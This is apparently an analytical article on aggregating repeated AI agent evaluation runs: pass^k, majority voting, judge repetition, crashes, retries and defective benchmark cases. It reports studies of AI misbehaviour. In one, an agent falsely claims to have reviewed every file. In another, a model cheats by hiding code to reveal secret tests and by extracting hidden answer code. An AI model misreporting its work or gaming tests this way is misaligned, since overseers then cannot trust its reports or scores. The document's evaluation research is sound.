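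They chose the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one is zero whenever a case has fewer than k successes, so it can't distinguish models on difficult tasks. The plug-in barely helps with this, since the score for a workflow with 5 successes in 20 is (5/20)^20, or about one in a trillion. It mainly changes the scores of nearly perfect cases, giving 0.36 for 19 successes and 0.12 for 18. This is partial credit for agents that almost pass, and someone who wants that could choose a lower k and keep the unbiased formula.

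The Claude Opus 5 row doesn't fit the stated method. Its published 47.53% is exactly 241/507, the strict count. Under the plug-in, every workflow with 19 successes would have raised that figure. Opus 5 had mixed results on 160 workflows and averaged about 12 successes on them, so at least a few very probably had close to 20. If the row contains the strict count, it is comparable with the other models' strict counts, not their published figures. Opus 5 would then lead GPT-5.4 by 22 percentage points on pass^20 instead of the published 17, although the two are only about one point apart per run.

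GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on per-run success but second on pass^20 by either method. It gave the same result in all 20 runs on 378 of the 507 workflows, completing 231 every time and failing 147 every time. GPT-5.4 gave the same result in all 20 runs on only 173. Astra is therefore much more repeatable than GPT-5.4, in its failures as well as its successes.

A score of 47.5% over 20 runs looks like a large gain in reliability over GPT-4o's pass^8 of under 25%, especially as the per-run rates are only five points apart. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two benchmarks have different tasks.

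Software agents show a similar drop. From their ten runs per issue on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass@5 and pass^5 with the unbiased formulas:

| Model and harness | Any of 5 runs (pass@5) | Per-run success | All 5 runs (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |

When all five runs must succeed, DeepSWE-preview's score falls to less than half of its per-run score, and Devstral-2's falls to about three quarters. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that better-performing models are more consistent. The table alone is weak support for that, since it compares two models in two different harnesses, and the harness strongly affects the score. Devstral-2 scored only 34.9% per run when the researchers moved it to R2E-Gym.

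### Why an agent that can do a task fails to repeat it

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of such drops on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. GPT-5 in a harness called Agent S3 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, and about 36% in all ten. The researchers then changed one factor at a time and compared scores over three runs.

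They first tried to reduce randomness in three small open models by setting the temperature to 0 and using routines whose results don't depend on batch size. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three still scored lower on pass^3 than on single runs, so sampling can't fully explain the gap. Giving the agent the same written plan in every run didn't close the gap either.

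In one test of the larger models, they made cosmetic changes to the desktop. In the other, they made each task's instructions clearer by using its grading script to state what success required.

| Model | Per-run success | pass^3 | pass^3 with cosmetic changes | pass^3 with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
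| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's pass^3 by twelve points. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent whose reading varies between runs will pass some and fail others. The agent then looks unreliable under pass^3, although the task is partly at fault. An operator who writes more precise requests than OSWorld's may therefore see more consistent results than the original scores suggest.

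### What the rule hides

The all-run rule gives no credit for partial success, so an evaluator can miss real progress. Kimi 2.5's pass^3 rose by only 2.5 points with the clearer instructions, which was not statistically significant. The improvement was significant when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared the number of successes on each task before and after the instructions changed. Many tasks had presumably moved from zero to one success in three runs, or from one to two, and neither change affects pass^3.

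Pass^k can also stay the same when results on individual tasks change, for example if a new version of an agent becomes reliable on ten tasks and unreliable on ten others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore count gains and losses separately and apply McNemar's test. If b tasks are gained and c are lost, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a large value means the difference between b and c is unlikely to be due to chance.

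A low pass^k score can mean that the agent is erratic or that it is consistently wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning over patient records, separates the two by splitting the share of cases on which all runs agree into those where they agree on the right verdict, which is pass^k, and those where they agree on a wrong one. A second run can alert a doctor to an erratic error, but not to one the system makes every time.

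### The score depends on k

Agent S3 with GPT-5 scores 45% on OSWorld when three runs must succeed and about 36% when ten must. Even a case that the agent solves with probability p = 0.99 on each run passes only 37% of the time at k = 100, and as k increases further, only cases on which the agent can never fail contribute to the score. Ranking a pass^5 from one paper against a pass^8 or a pass^20 from another therefore makes no sense, even on the same benchmark.

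Readers who have the success counts from n runs per case can calculate pass^k for every k up to n without running the agent again. The 20 runs in Thinkingbox, for example, would yield a pass^8 to compare with an evaluation that made only eight. The τ-bench, KTH and Thinkingbox papers all include a curve of pass^k against k, which also allows such comparisons.

### One grading error can fail a case

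Suppose an agent never fails, but the grader wrongly rejects 2% of its runs at random. The per-run score is 98%. If all ten runs of a case must succeed, the agent passes only 82% of its cases (0.98^10), and with twenty runs only 67%.

Random grading mistakes in the agent's favour distort the result much less than random mistakes against it. For an agent with p = 0.9, the true pass^10 is 35%. A grader that wrongly accepts 2% of failed runs raises the measured figure to 36%, while one that wrongly rejects 2% of successful runs lowers it to 28%. This is because a single false rejection fails the whole case, while a false acceptance changes the grade only if all the other runs pass.

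A case with a faulty answer key fails on every run and gets a zero under any rule. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues inspected 40 failed runs by GPT-4o and traced four of them to typing errors or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions, which they then corrected. While building the benchmark, they had also run each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks with zero or low success. This is a good way to find cases that are broken every time, but it is less likely to catch a fault that spoils one run in fifty, and pass^k is unusually sensitive to such faults.

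Anything else that causes an occasional failure has the same effect. Li and colleagues count a run as failed if the model's provider returns an error, so one such error in twenty runs removes a workflow from the strict count. Their simulated user also made mistakes. Two LLM judges checked 19,390 of its messages and flagged 6.3% as containing a contradiction or an unsupported claim that could affect the task. The share was 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 10.4% in those with GPT-5.4. These mistakes could explain part of the large gap between the two models' pass^20 scores, but the evidence is thin because two human reviewers each confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged messages, and a flawed message doesn't always make the run fail.

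An evaluator who uses the all-run rule should therefore read the failed runs of cases that almost passed. A case with nineteen successes and one failure fails because of that one run, and the evaluator only has to read one transcript to check it.

### The case for a strict rule

When an agent runs unattended, a 65% average success rate doesn't help the customer whose refund went to the wrong account. Using the any-run rule means assuming that someone will notice a failure and try again, and Li and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They examined 79,853 failed runs by twelve models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed the database and closed the conversation normally, with no explicit error in the last tool response. An operator who checked only for those signs would have thought the work was finished. In 43% of the failed runs, the database contained extra changes that the task didn't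 call for, so a second attempt would have started from damaged records.

This argument supports counting failures, but it doesn't by itself support pass^k. A customer who makes one request gets one run, so the per-run success rate is enough to work out what share of these customers see a failure. Milletarì and Kundu call single-attempt success a central measure of practical performance because users don't want to ask an agent repeatedly to solve a task.

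Pass^k is more useful when the same job recurs, such as compiling a nightly report, or when a company has to decide which kinds of work to delegate. In Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4 succeeds on more runs than GPT-6 Astra, but a company that delegated only workflows with no observed failures could hand over 231 if it used Astra and 128 if it used GPT-5.4. It would still need some protection against errors, because an agent that fails once in a hundred runs has about an 82% chance of completing twenty in a row.

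## Majority rules: most runs decide

A case with nineteen successes in twenty runs fails under the all-run rule and passes under the majority rule. A case with eleven successes and nine failures gets the same two grades. The majority rule keeps an occasional failure from deciding the grade, but it also passes an agent that fails almost half the time.

### How a vote moves a case towards 0 or 1

Suppose the agent succeeds on a case with probability 0.6. With one run, the case passes 60% of the time. With three runs, at least two must succeed, which happens 64.8% of the time. With five runs, the case passes 68.3% of the time.

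To see where the increase comes from, add two runs to a finished set of three. As the proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out, two further votes can change the result only if it hung on a single vote. That leaves two possibilities:

- The case was failing with one success in three (probability 0.288), and both new runs succeed (0.36). The grade changes to a pass. This happens 10.4% of the time.
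- The case was passing with two successes in three (0.432), and both new runs fail (0.16). The grade changes to a fail. This happens 6.9% of the time.

The difference is 3.5 percentage points, which takes the pass rate from 64.8% to 68.3%. In general, if k = 2m + 1, going from k runs to k + 2 changes the chance of passing by

C(k, m) × (p(1 − p))^(m+1) × (2p − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative, so two more runs raise the chance of passing when p is above one half, lower it when p is below one half, and do not change it when p is one half.

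| Runs | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 32% | 50% | 59% | 68% | 94% |
| 21 | 17% | 50% | 68% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 101 | 2% | 50% | 84% | 98% | above 99.9% |

With enough runs, the share of successes settles close to p, so a case with p = 0.6 almost always passes and one with p = 0.4 almost never does. For an odd number of runs k and p above one half, *Odds Law* (2026) gives a lower bound of 1 − exp(−2k(p − ½)²) on the chance of passing. This bound is conservative. For p = 0.6, it reaches 95% at 151 runs, while the exact calculation reaches 95% at about 70.

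### Why the jury theorem doesn't settle the matter

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 applies the same result to people. If jurors vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. The theorem suggests that majority voting can remove errors.

The theorem's mathematics applies to agent runs, but its interpretation does not. The theorem concerns two alternatives of which "exactly one is objectively 'correct'" (Dietrich, 2008). A defendant either committed the crime or did not, so a juror whose vote doesn't match the facts has made a mistake. But if an agent books the right flight three times and the wrong one twice, all five bookings happened, and the two wrong ones aren't mistaken reports that a majority vote can correct. The agent's probability of success,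 p, may be about 0.6, and neither a grade of 0 nor a grade of 1 is close to that.

The analogy does hold for one question, which is whether the agent succeeds on this case more often than it fails. A majority of many runs will nearly always give the right answer unless the success rate p is very close to one half. But not many people need that answer. If a booking fails 40% of the time, knowing that it usually works is of little use to the customer.

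A majority grade can exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. Suppose three agents each attempt ten cases five times, and on every case agent A succeeds twice, B three times and C five times. Their per-run success rates are 40%, 60% and 100%, but their majority scores are 0%, 100% and 100%. The 20-point difference between A and B becomes 100 points, and the 40-point difference between B and C disappears.

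In the ten-case example from earlier sections, with 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 successes, seven cases pass under the majority rule. Six of the 35 runs on those cases failed, or about one in six, and three runs on the failing cases succeeded. The majority result leaves out both.

### Stable grades, unstable behaviour

If an agent passes a case with probability p = 0.8, two single runs give the same result 68% of the time. Two majority grades agree 89% of the time if each is based on five runs, and more than 99% of the time if each is based on 21. The majority rule makes the grade more repeatable, but the agent still fails one run in five, so getting the same grade twice doesn't show that the agent is consistent.

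Voting doesn't achieve even that when p is near one half. At p = 0.5, two majority grades agree half the time, no matter how many runs each uses, and at p = 0.55 two sets of 21 runs agree only 56% of the time. If the success rates observed in the ten-case example were the true probabilities, a second set of five runs per case would change about 1.1 of the ten grades on average. Most of those changes would come from the three cases with two or three successes.

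The headline can hide these changes too, because a case that moves from pass to fail cancels one that moves the other way. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a similar effect with an LLM judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperature 0, compared the same 50 pairs of answers from two models ten times. The same model won overall every time, but the verdict varied on ten of the pairs. On those ten, two repeats disagreed 32% of the time.

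### Ties, even numbers and missing majorities

An even number of runs can end in a tie. With p = 0.6, four runs tie 35% of the time. With p = 0.5, four runs tie 38% of the time and ten runs tie 25% of the time.

An evaluator can count a tie as a failure, leave the case ungraded, make another run or give half credit. With half credit, a fourth run doesn't change the expected grade. At p = 0.6, three runs give a pass rate of 64.8%. Four runs give a majority of successes 47.5% of the time and a tie 34.6% of the time, and adding half of the ties to the passes gives 64.8% again. The fourth run can change the result only by turning a 2–1 majority into a tie, and it does this to passes exactly as often as to fails. An evaluator who plans to use a majority rule should therefore choose an odd number of runs.

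An even number of judges can also tie. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three LLM judges vote on each assertion about an agent's answer. The two judges other than Claude 4.6 Opus disagreed on 14.0% of the assertions, so a panel of just those two would have had no verdict on them.

An odd number of runs doesn't guarantee a majority when more than two results are possible. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files, then compared each agent's report with the files it had read from. They gave Claude Opus 5 five collections, 20 times each. It read at least part of every file in 39 of the 100 runs, falsely claimed a complete review in 36 and admitted that its review was incomplete in 25. None of these results has a majority. Reporting only the most common one would make Opus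 5 appear to look at every file, though it failed to do so in 61% of the runs.

### Voting over the agent's runs

Few published evaluations appear to grade the agent's own runs by majority. *Think Before You Act* makes three runs per task. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, makes five, and Bjarnason and colleagues made ten. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), which tests agents that operate Android phones, makes two. All four report the average success rate, and all but *SWE-Marathon* add pass@k and pass^k, but none lists a majority grade.

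Four papers are too few to show how common majority grading is, and evaluators can adopt it easily. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect illustrates repeated runs with a science test that is run five times and graded by `mode`, which is the same as a majority on pass/fail results. However, that example is a multiple-choice test, not an agent task.

The best argument for majority voting is that it protects the grade against failures that aren't the agent's fault, such as a server error in one run of five. But it also discards failures that are the agent's fault, and the final grade doesn't show which kind was discarded. An evaluator who reads the failed runs can deal with the server error directly and keep the rest. Repeated runs are usually meant to measure the agent's unreliability, and in a safety test the outvoted failures could be the harmful ones.

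### Voting as part of the agent

If a developer builds a vote over answers into the product, the vote is part of what the user receives, so an evaluator should count its benefit.

In *ArcticSwarm*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured that benefit on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult search questions about a fixed collection of documents. With Qwen 3.5-27B, a single run answered 48.4% of the questions correctly, while the most frequent answer among 20 runs was correct for 62.5%. For 174 questions, none of the 20 runs found the right answer, so even a perfect method of choosing among the answers would have reached only 79%. Voting achieved a little under half of that possible improvement over a single run and used about twenty times as many tokens.

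When a product takes a vote over twenty attempts, the attempts and the vote together count as one run. To find out whether the product is reliable, an evaluator has to repeat the whole process, so five runs take 100 attempts. Counting each attempt as a separate run would measure the agent without the vote.

### Voting over gradings of one output

Majority voting makes the most sense when a judge grades the same finished output several times. If the pass criterion is clear and the judge accepts the output twice and rejects it once, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. As in a jury trial, there is a correct answer, and voting is a way to find it.

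*PPTBench* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses voting this way. Agents rebuild 500 diagrams from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides, making one slide per diagram. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then examines each slide in three independent rounds, so only the judging is repeated.

In each round, the judge first checks that the diagram's steps and arrows are right and then that the slide is legible. A slide has to pass both checks in at least two of the three rounds. Suppose the judge rejects the arrows in one round, accepts them but finds the text illegible in another, and accepts both in the third. The slide scores zero because it passed both checks in only one round, even though the judge accepted the arrows in two.

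Wang and colleagues recalculated the results for GPT-6 Astra under three rules, at five settings for how much reasoning the model does. The table gives how many of the 500 slides passed, then the mean score out of 100. The published results use the majority rule.

| Reasoning effort | Passed, one round enough | Passed, majority | Passed, all three rounds | Score, one round enough | Score, majority | Score, all three rounds |
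|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 335 | 315 | 279 | 63.15 | 59.42 | 52.81 |
| Medium | 382 | 358 | 324 | 72.60 | 68.16 | 61.78 |
| High | 421 | 404 | 366 | 80.56 | 77.34 | 70.20 |
| Extra high | 392 | 374 | 354 | 75.94 | 72.60 | 68.85 |
| Max | 373 | 355 | 322 | 72.10 | 68.76 | 62.59 |

At high effort, 17 of the 500 slides passed in exactly one round and 38 in exactly two, so the judge's verdicts were split on 55 slides. The pass rate for the same slides ranges from 73% to 84%, depending on the rule for settling those splits.

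Medium has a higher mean score than Max if one passing round is enough, but a lower one under the majority rule. Medium passes more slides than Max under all three rules, though only two more when all rounds must pass. The mean also depends on visual detail, and the Max slides that pass the majority vote average 96.8 for detail, against 95.2 for Medium. The change in order is probably not meaningful, because when Wang and colleagues resampled the tasks, they couldn't confidently separate even High from Extra high, which are almost five points apart.

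*PPTBench* uses a majority vote over three rounds only to decide whether a slide passes the checks. For visual detail, it uses something closer to a worst-case rule, in which a defect recorded in any passing round lowers the score. Counting only defects recorded in at least two passing rounds would raise the average detail score of passing slides by 5.89 points.

Wang and colleagues tested how much voting helps by collecting a second set of three rounds for each of 200 slides. The majority verdicts from the two sets agreed on 96.0% of the slides. In a separate comparison of single rounds, three repeats were unanimous on 87.5%. To compare this figure with the 96.0%, we can convert it to agreement between pairs of rounds. The other 25 slides each had a 2–1 split, in which two of the three possible pairs disagree, so any two single rounds agreed on about 91.7% of the slides on average. Voting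 therefore reduced disagreement from about 8% to 4%.

Agreement with people was lower. The judge's majority verdict matched that of three human annotators on 86.5% of the slides. It failed 15 slides that the annotators passed and passed 12 that they failed. More rounds would probably remove few of these errors, since the judge's verdicts are already quite repeatable.

The jury theorem helps explain the limit. It requires jurors to be competent, meaning right more often than wrong, and independent. Dietrich argues that no single notion of probability justifies both assumptions, and an LLM judge illustrates this. On any one slide, repeated gradings can be independent, but the judge may be wrong more often than right, for instance because it tends to miss a moved arrowhead. More votes then make a wrong majority more likely. Averaged over all slides, the judge is right more often than wrong,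 but its gradings are no longer independent, because one wrong verdict on a slide makes another wrong verdict on that slide more likely.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that repeated votes by one judge improved its accuracy, especially on coding tasks, but the gains diminished as votes were added because the remaining errors were consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives an example of consistent error. When the small model Qwen 3 8B compared pairs of answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, its individual verdicts matched its own majority verdict 99.5% of the time. Yet it changed its verdict on 18.9% of the items when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, a problem that voting over repeats in the same order would not reveal.

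How many gradings are worth running depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority needed 11 gradings on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50. Smyth and colleagues found much less noise. For each of the 774 runs in which an agent had not looked at every file, they had Claude Opus 4.8 judge eight times whether the agent's report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a complete review. All eight verdicts agreed for 705 reports, or 91.1%.

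Eight verdicts with three possible labels may not produce a majority, so Smyth and colleagues compared single verdicts with the most common one. A single verdict matched it 97.7% of the time. Of the 69 reports with mixed verdicts, 43 were split between omitting the gap and making a false claim. Both count as misleading, so these splits didn't affect the main result. The share of misleading reports was 80.4% with one verdict per report and 81.1% when the researchers resampled from all eight. When a judge is this consistent, extra money is better spent on more agent runs than on more verdicts.

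They treated variation in the agent differently. They ran each agent 20 times on each collection of files and reported how often each kind of result occurred, without using a vote to combine the 20 runs into one result.

An evaluator can use both kinds of repetition by grading each run several times, taking the majority grade, and then combining the runs. The previous section described an agent that never fails but whose grader wrongly rejects 2% of runs at random. If all ten runs must pass, only 82% of cases pass. With three gradings of each run and a majority vote, the chance of wrongly rejecting a run falls to about 0.12%, and 99% of cases pass. The vote removes most of the grader's random errors, and the all-run rule still counts every failure by the agent.

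## Which runs enter the count

Some runs don't end in a clear success or failure. They crash or time out, the grader can't score them, or the agent cheats. The evaluator has to count each of these runs as a failure, repeat it or leave it out, and then apply the combining rule only to the runs that remain.

Suppose an agent succeeds on four runs of a case and the fifth run crashes:

| Treatment of the crash | All runs must pass | Majority | Per-run success |
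|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | Fail | Pass | 80% |
| Leave it out | Pass, on four runs | Pass | 100% |
| Run again, with a 0.8 chance of success | Pass 80% of the time | Pass | 96% on average |

The majority grade is the same here either way, but it can change when the count is close. With two successes, two failures and a crash, the case fails if the crash counts as a failure and is tied if the evaluator leaves the crash out.

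In the ten-case example, suppose the fifth run crashed in each of the two cases with four successes. Leaving out those two runs raises the all-run headline from 30% to 50%, while the majority headline stays at 70%. The per-run success rate rises from 64% to 67% if the evaluator divides 32 successes by 48 runs, or to 68% if the evaluator averages the ten cases' success rates. The two methods now give different results because the cases have different numbers of runs.

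Leaving out a run also makes the all-run rule easier to satisfy, even if the crash happened by chance. At p = 0.8, an agent passes five runs in a row 33% of the time and four in a row 41% of the time. Inspect's `at_least_5` avoids this because it requires five successes, so a case with four successes and a missing run fails.

### Crashes and timeouts

An agent has failed the task if it crashes the machine by filling its memory, but not if the cloud provider shuts the machine down. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the infrastructure set-up can move coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. According to ZenML's summary of the investigation, about 6% of tasks in Anthropic's internal runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 failed because of infrastructure errors unrelated to the model's ability.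 If every run had an independent 6% chance of such an error and these errors counted as failures, an agent that otherwise never fails would score 94% per run. With five runs per case, it would score 99.8% under the majority rule and 73% under the all-run rule.

Timeouts are harder to classify because either a slow server or a slow agent can cause them. LatticeFlow AI's *Python Scorers*, the documentation of a commercial evaluation tool, treats a server timeout as a missing result because a zero would bias the score downwards. That is reasonable when the server never answered. But if the agent used up its time limit on an approach that didn't work, leaving out the run biases the score upwards. An agent with six successes, two wrong answers and two such timeouts scores 60% if the timeouts count and 75% if they don't.

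A better solution is to make these runs rare. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, the maintainers ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the final results. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are model refusals or outputs that exceed the token limit. The model causes these, so a capability test should normally count them as failures.

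The software's defaults may not match the evaluator's intentions. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error by default. If the evaluator lets it continue, runs with errors get no score unless `score_on_error` is set, in which case Inspect grades whatever the agent had done up to that point. Inspect grades refusals by default, but the `fail_on_refusal` setting turns them into errors. Using `fail_on_refusal` without `score_on_error` can therefore remove refusals from the score.

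### Runs the grader cannot score

UK AISI's standard text-matching scorers mark a run as incorrect if the agent gives no answer or gives one in the wrong format. If an LLM judge returns a verdict that the software can't read, the run goes unscored, according to UK AISI's documentation. This division is sensible because only the missing or misformatted answer is the agent's fault.

A case with three successes and two unscored runs passes under the majority rule whether the unscored runs are left out or counted as failures. Under the all-run rule, it passes only if they are left out. Its per-run success rate is 100% if they are left out and 60% if they are counted as failures. The evaluator can instead have the judge grade the unscored runs again, because the agent's work still exists.

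Unscored runs are also easy to overlook. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* explains that Inspect combines the runs of a case before it counts unscored results. Under the default `mean`, a case with one success and four unscored runs therefore gets a grade of 1 and adds nothing to the unscored count.

### Leaving out whole cases

For single runs, *CliniCARE-Bench* counts a missing or unreadable verdict as wrong. For pass^k, it includes only cases with a gradeable verdict in every attempt, because the measure is undefined if any result is missing. This rule can exclude the hardest cases, since more can usually go wrong in long, complicated tasks.

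Suppose that 80 of 100 cases are easy and the agent always passes them. On each run of the other 20, it has a 40% chance of succeeding, a 40% chance of failing and a 20% chance of crashing. If crashes count as failures, pass^3 is about 81%. Under the eligibility rule, only about ten of the hard cases remain, and pass^3 is 90%. Even if the agent did not cause the crashes, 90% is too high, because without crashes it would succeed on half of its runs on the hard cases and pass^3 would be 82.5%.

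The problem grows with k. If each run has a 5% chance of producing no verdict, 86% of cases remain after three runs and only 60% after ten. Two agents can also lose different cases, and their scores then no longer refer to the same test.

None of this affected the published results, because the researchers reran the attempts they lost to technical faults. The calculation for each of the five systems tested three times therefore included all 148 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 passed all three attempts on 95 cases, or 64.2%. Excluding ten of the other 53 cases would have raised this to 68.8%.

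### Automatic retries

A retry keeps the number of runs constant, but can also give the agent a second chance. Suppose a run succeeds with probability 0.6, fails with probability 0.2 and crashes with probability 0.2. With five runs per case, the expected results are:

| Treatment of crashes | Per-run success | Majority | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60% | 68% | 8% |
| Retry once | 72% | 86% | 19% |
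| Retry until the run finishes | 75% | 90% | 24% |

If a bad network connection causes the crashes, the last row is the fairest, because the agent succeeds on three quarters of the runs it is able to finish. If the agent's own code causes them, the first row is fairest. In its documentation, UK AISI warns that if only certain inputs trigger a bug, retries would give the agent extra attempts at exactly those inputs, and it recommends checking whether the results of retried runs differ significantly from the rest.

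That check requires a record of the retries. Inspect retries individual runs only if the evaluator asks it to, and then keeps the original errors in the log. However, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai*, its function for running a set of evaluations makes up to ten retry attempts by default and then cleans up the failed log files. A recipe from LangChain, which makes tools for building and testing agents, leaves crashed runs out of the log and then reruns those examples. A reader could therefore see fifty clean results without learning how many runs crashed first.

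Some runs hang on every attempt, so retrying them would never end. Inspect lets the evaluator close such runs as errors and can then mark the whole log as a "success". That status means only that the evaluation is complete, and some runs may have no score.

### Runs in which the agent cheated

An agent can pass a test without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer key. Suppose it succeeds honestly on two runs of a case and cheats on three. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a per-run success rate of 40%, and the case fails under both the majority and worst-case rules. Counting them as successes gives 100%, and the case passes under both. Discarding them also gives 100% and a pass under both rules, but based on only two runs.

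METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, met this problem in June when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

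| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure a horizon anywhere near 270 hours, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR believes the model is not far beyond the state of the art.

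Counting runs with cheating as failures measures how often the agent does the work within the rules, but it may understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have succeeded without the shortcut. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding these runs means assuming that the agent would have done as well on them as on its honest runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Both discarding the runs and counting them as failures also depend on detecting the cheating, because an undetected cheat is counted as a success.

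### Runs chosen as "representative"

An evaluator may repeat the whole evaluation and then publish one repeat as representative. With a single run per case, the all-run, majority and per-run figures are identical, so the published result depends on which repeat the evaluator picks. If the five repeats in the ten-case example succeeded on 8, 7, 6, 6 and 5 cases, the evaluator could report a success rate from 50% to 80%. If they picked a run separately for each case, the range would be 30% to 90%.

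Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points between repeats, even at temperature 0. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten repeats is on average about 2.3 points above the mean. They warn that improvements of this size, two to three points, may be noise. An evaluator who decides in advance to publish the first repeat avoids this bias, though the result is still noisier than the average of all ten.

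### Runs that affect one another

The formulas for pass^k and the other rules assume independent runs. A cache that stores the model's output and returns it on later runs breaks this assumption completely, because five runs become five copies of one. At p = 0.8, an agent then passes 80% of the time under every rule. With five independent runs, it would pass 33% of the time under the all-run rule and 94% under the majority rule. Inspect has an option to cache model output, and anyone who uses a cache should check that repeated runs don't share it.

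Files from an earlier run can help the agent. Suppose it solves a case with probability 0.5, but after its first success the finished solution stays on the disk and every later run copies it. Over five runs, the expected per-run success rate rises from 50% to 81%. The chance of passing under the majority rule rises from 50% to 88%. Under the all-run rule it rises from 3% to 50%, because the agent only has to succeed on the first run. An agent that keeps notes between runs can gain in the same way. If the product has such a memory, the gain is real, but the runs then measure how the agent learns over a series of attempts.

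Shared state can also lower an agent's score. If the first run refunds an order and nobody resets the database, the next four runs may have nothing left to refund. A perfect agent would then score 20% and fail under both the majority and all-run rules.

When an outage makes several runs fail, the order of the runs can affect the score. Suppose a perfect agent attempts ten cases five times each, and an outage makes ten of the fifty runs fail. If the evaluator finished each case before starting the next, all five runs of two cases might fail, and the score would be 80% under every rule. If the evaluator instead ran all ten cases once before starting the second round, each case might have one failed run. The per-run success rate would still be 80%, but the majority score would be 100% and the all-run score 0%. Recording when each run took place makes such an outage easy to spot, and the evaluator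 can then repeat all the affected runs, whatever their results.

### Defective cases

Running a case more times doesn't fix a wrong answer key. In the ten-case example, suppose the case with no successes is impossible to pass because its answer key is wrong. Removing it raises the all-run headline from 30% to 33%, the per-run success rate from 64% to 71% and the majority headline from 70% to 78%.

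Such defects are common even in well-known benchmarks. A page on Princeton's reliability site, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. The site also offers a version with only the other 26 tasks. An agent that always passed those 26 and always failed the rest would score 52% on the full set under every rule, and the score would look trustworthy because it never varied between runs.

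Four of the 13 agents on the site's leaderboard for the full set score above 52%, so at least some of the 24 tasks can be passed. If an agent chooses the accepted reading of an ambiguous task half the time, the task lowers its expected score by half a case under the per-run mean, but by almost a whole case under the all-run rule with five runs.

*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some instructions were too specific, some automated checks were too loose, and some environments had changed since release because they relied on outside software. Correcting the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their order (rank correlation 0.958).

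Repairing or removing cases can itself introduce bias. An evaluator who inspects only the cases an agent failed will find answer keys that are too strict but miss checks that accept wrong work.

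## How run-to-run variance is counted

In the ten-case example, the agent succeeds on 64% of its fifty runs. The standard error of that figure is about 5.5 percentage points if the evaluator cares only about these ten cases, and 11.1 points if the cases stand for a larger set of similar tasks. A common shortcut gives 6.8 points, which is wrong for both purposes. (The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times.)

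### Two sources of error in an average

Suppose an evaluator runs M cases N times each and publishes the average. The error has two parts.

- *Within cases.* One run of a case with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the average of N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. Averaging over M cases divides this by M again, which gives the mean of p(1 − p) divided by MN.
- *Between cases.* Even an evaluator who knew every p exactly would get a different headline from a different draw of cases. If p varies from case to case with variance τ², the average of M draws has variance τ²/M.

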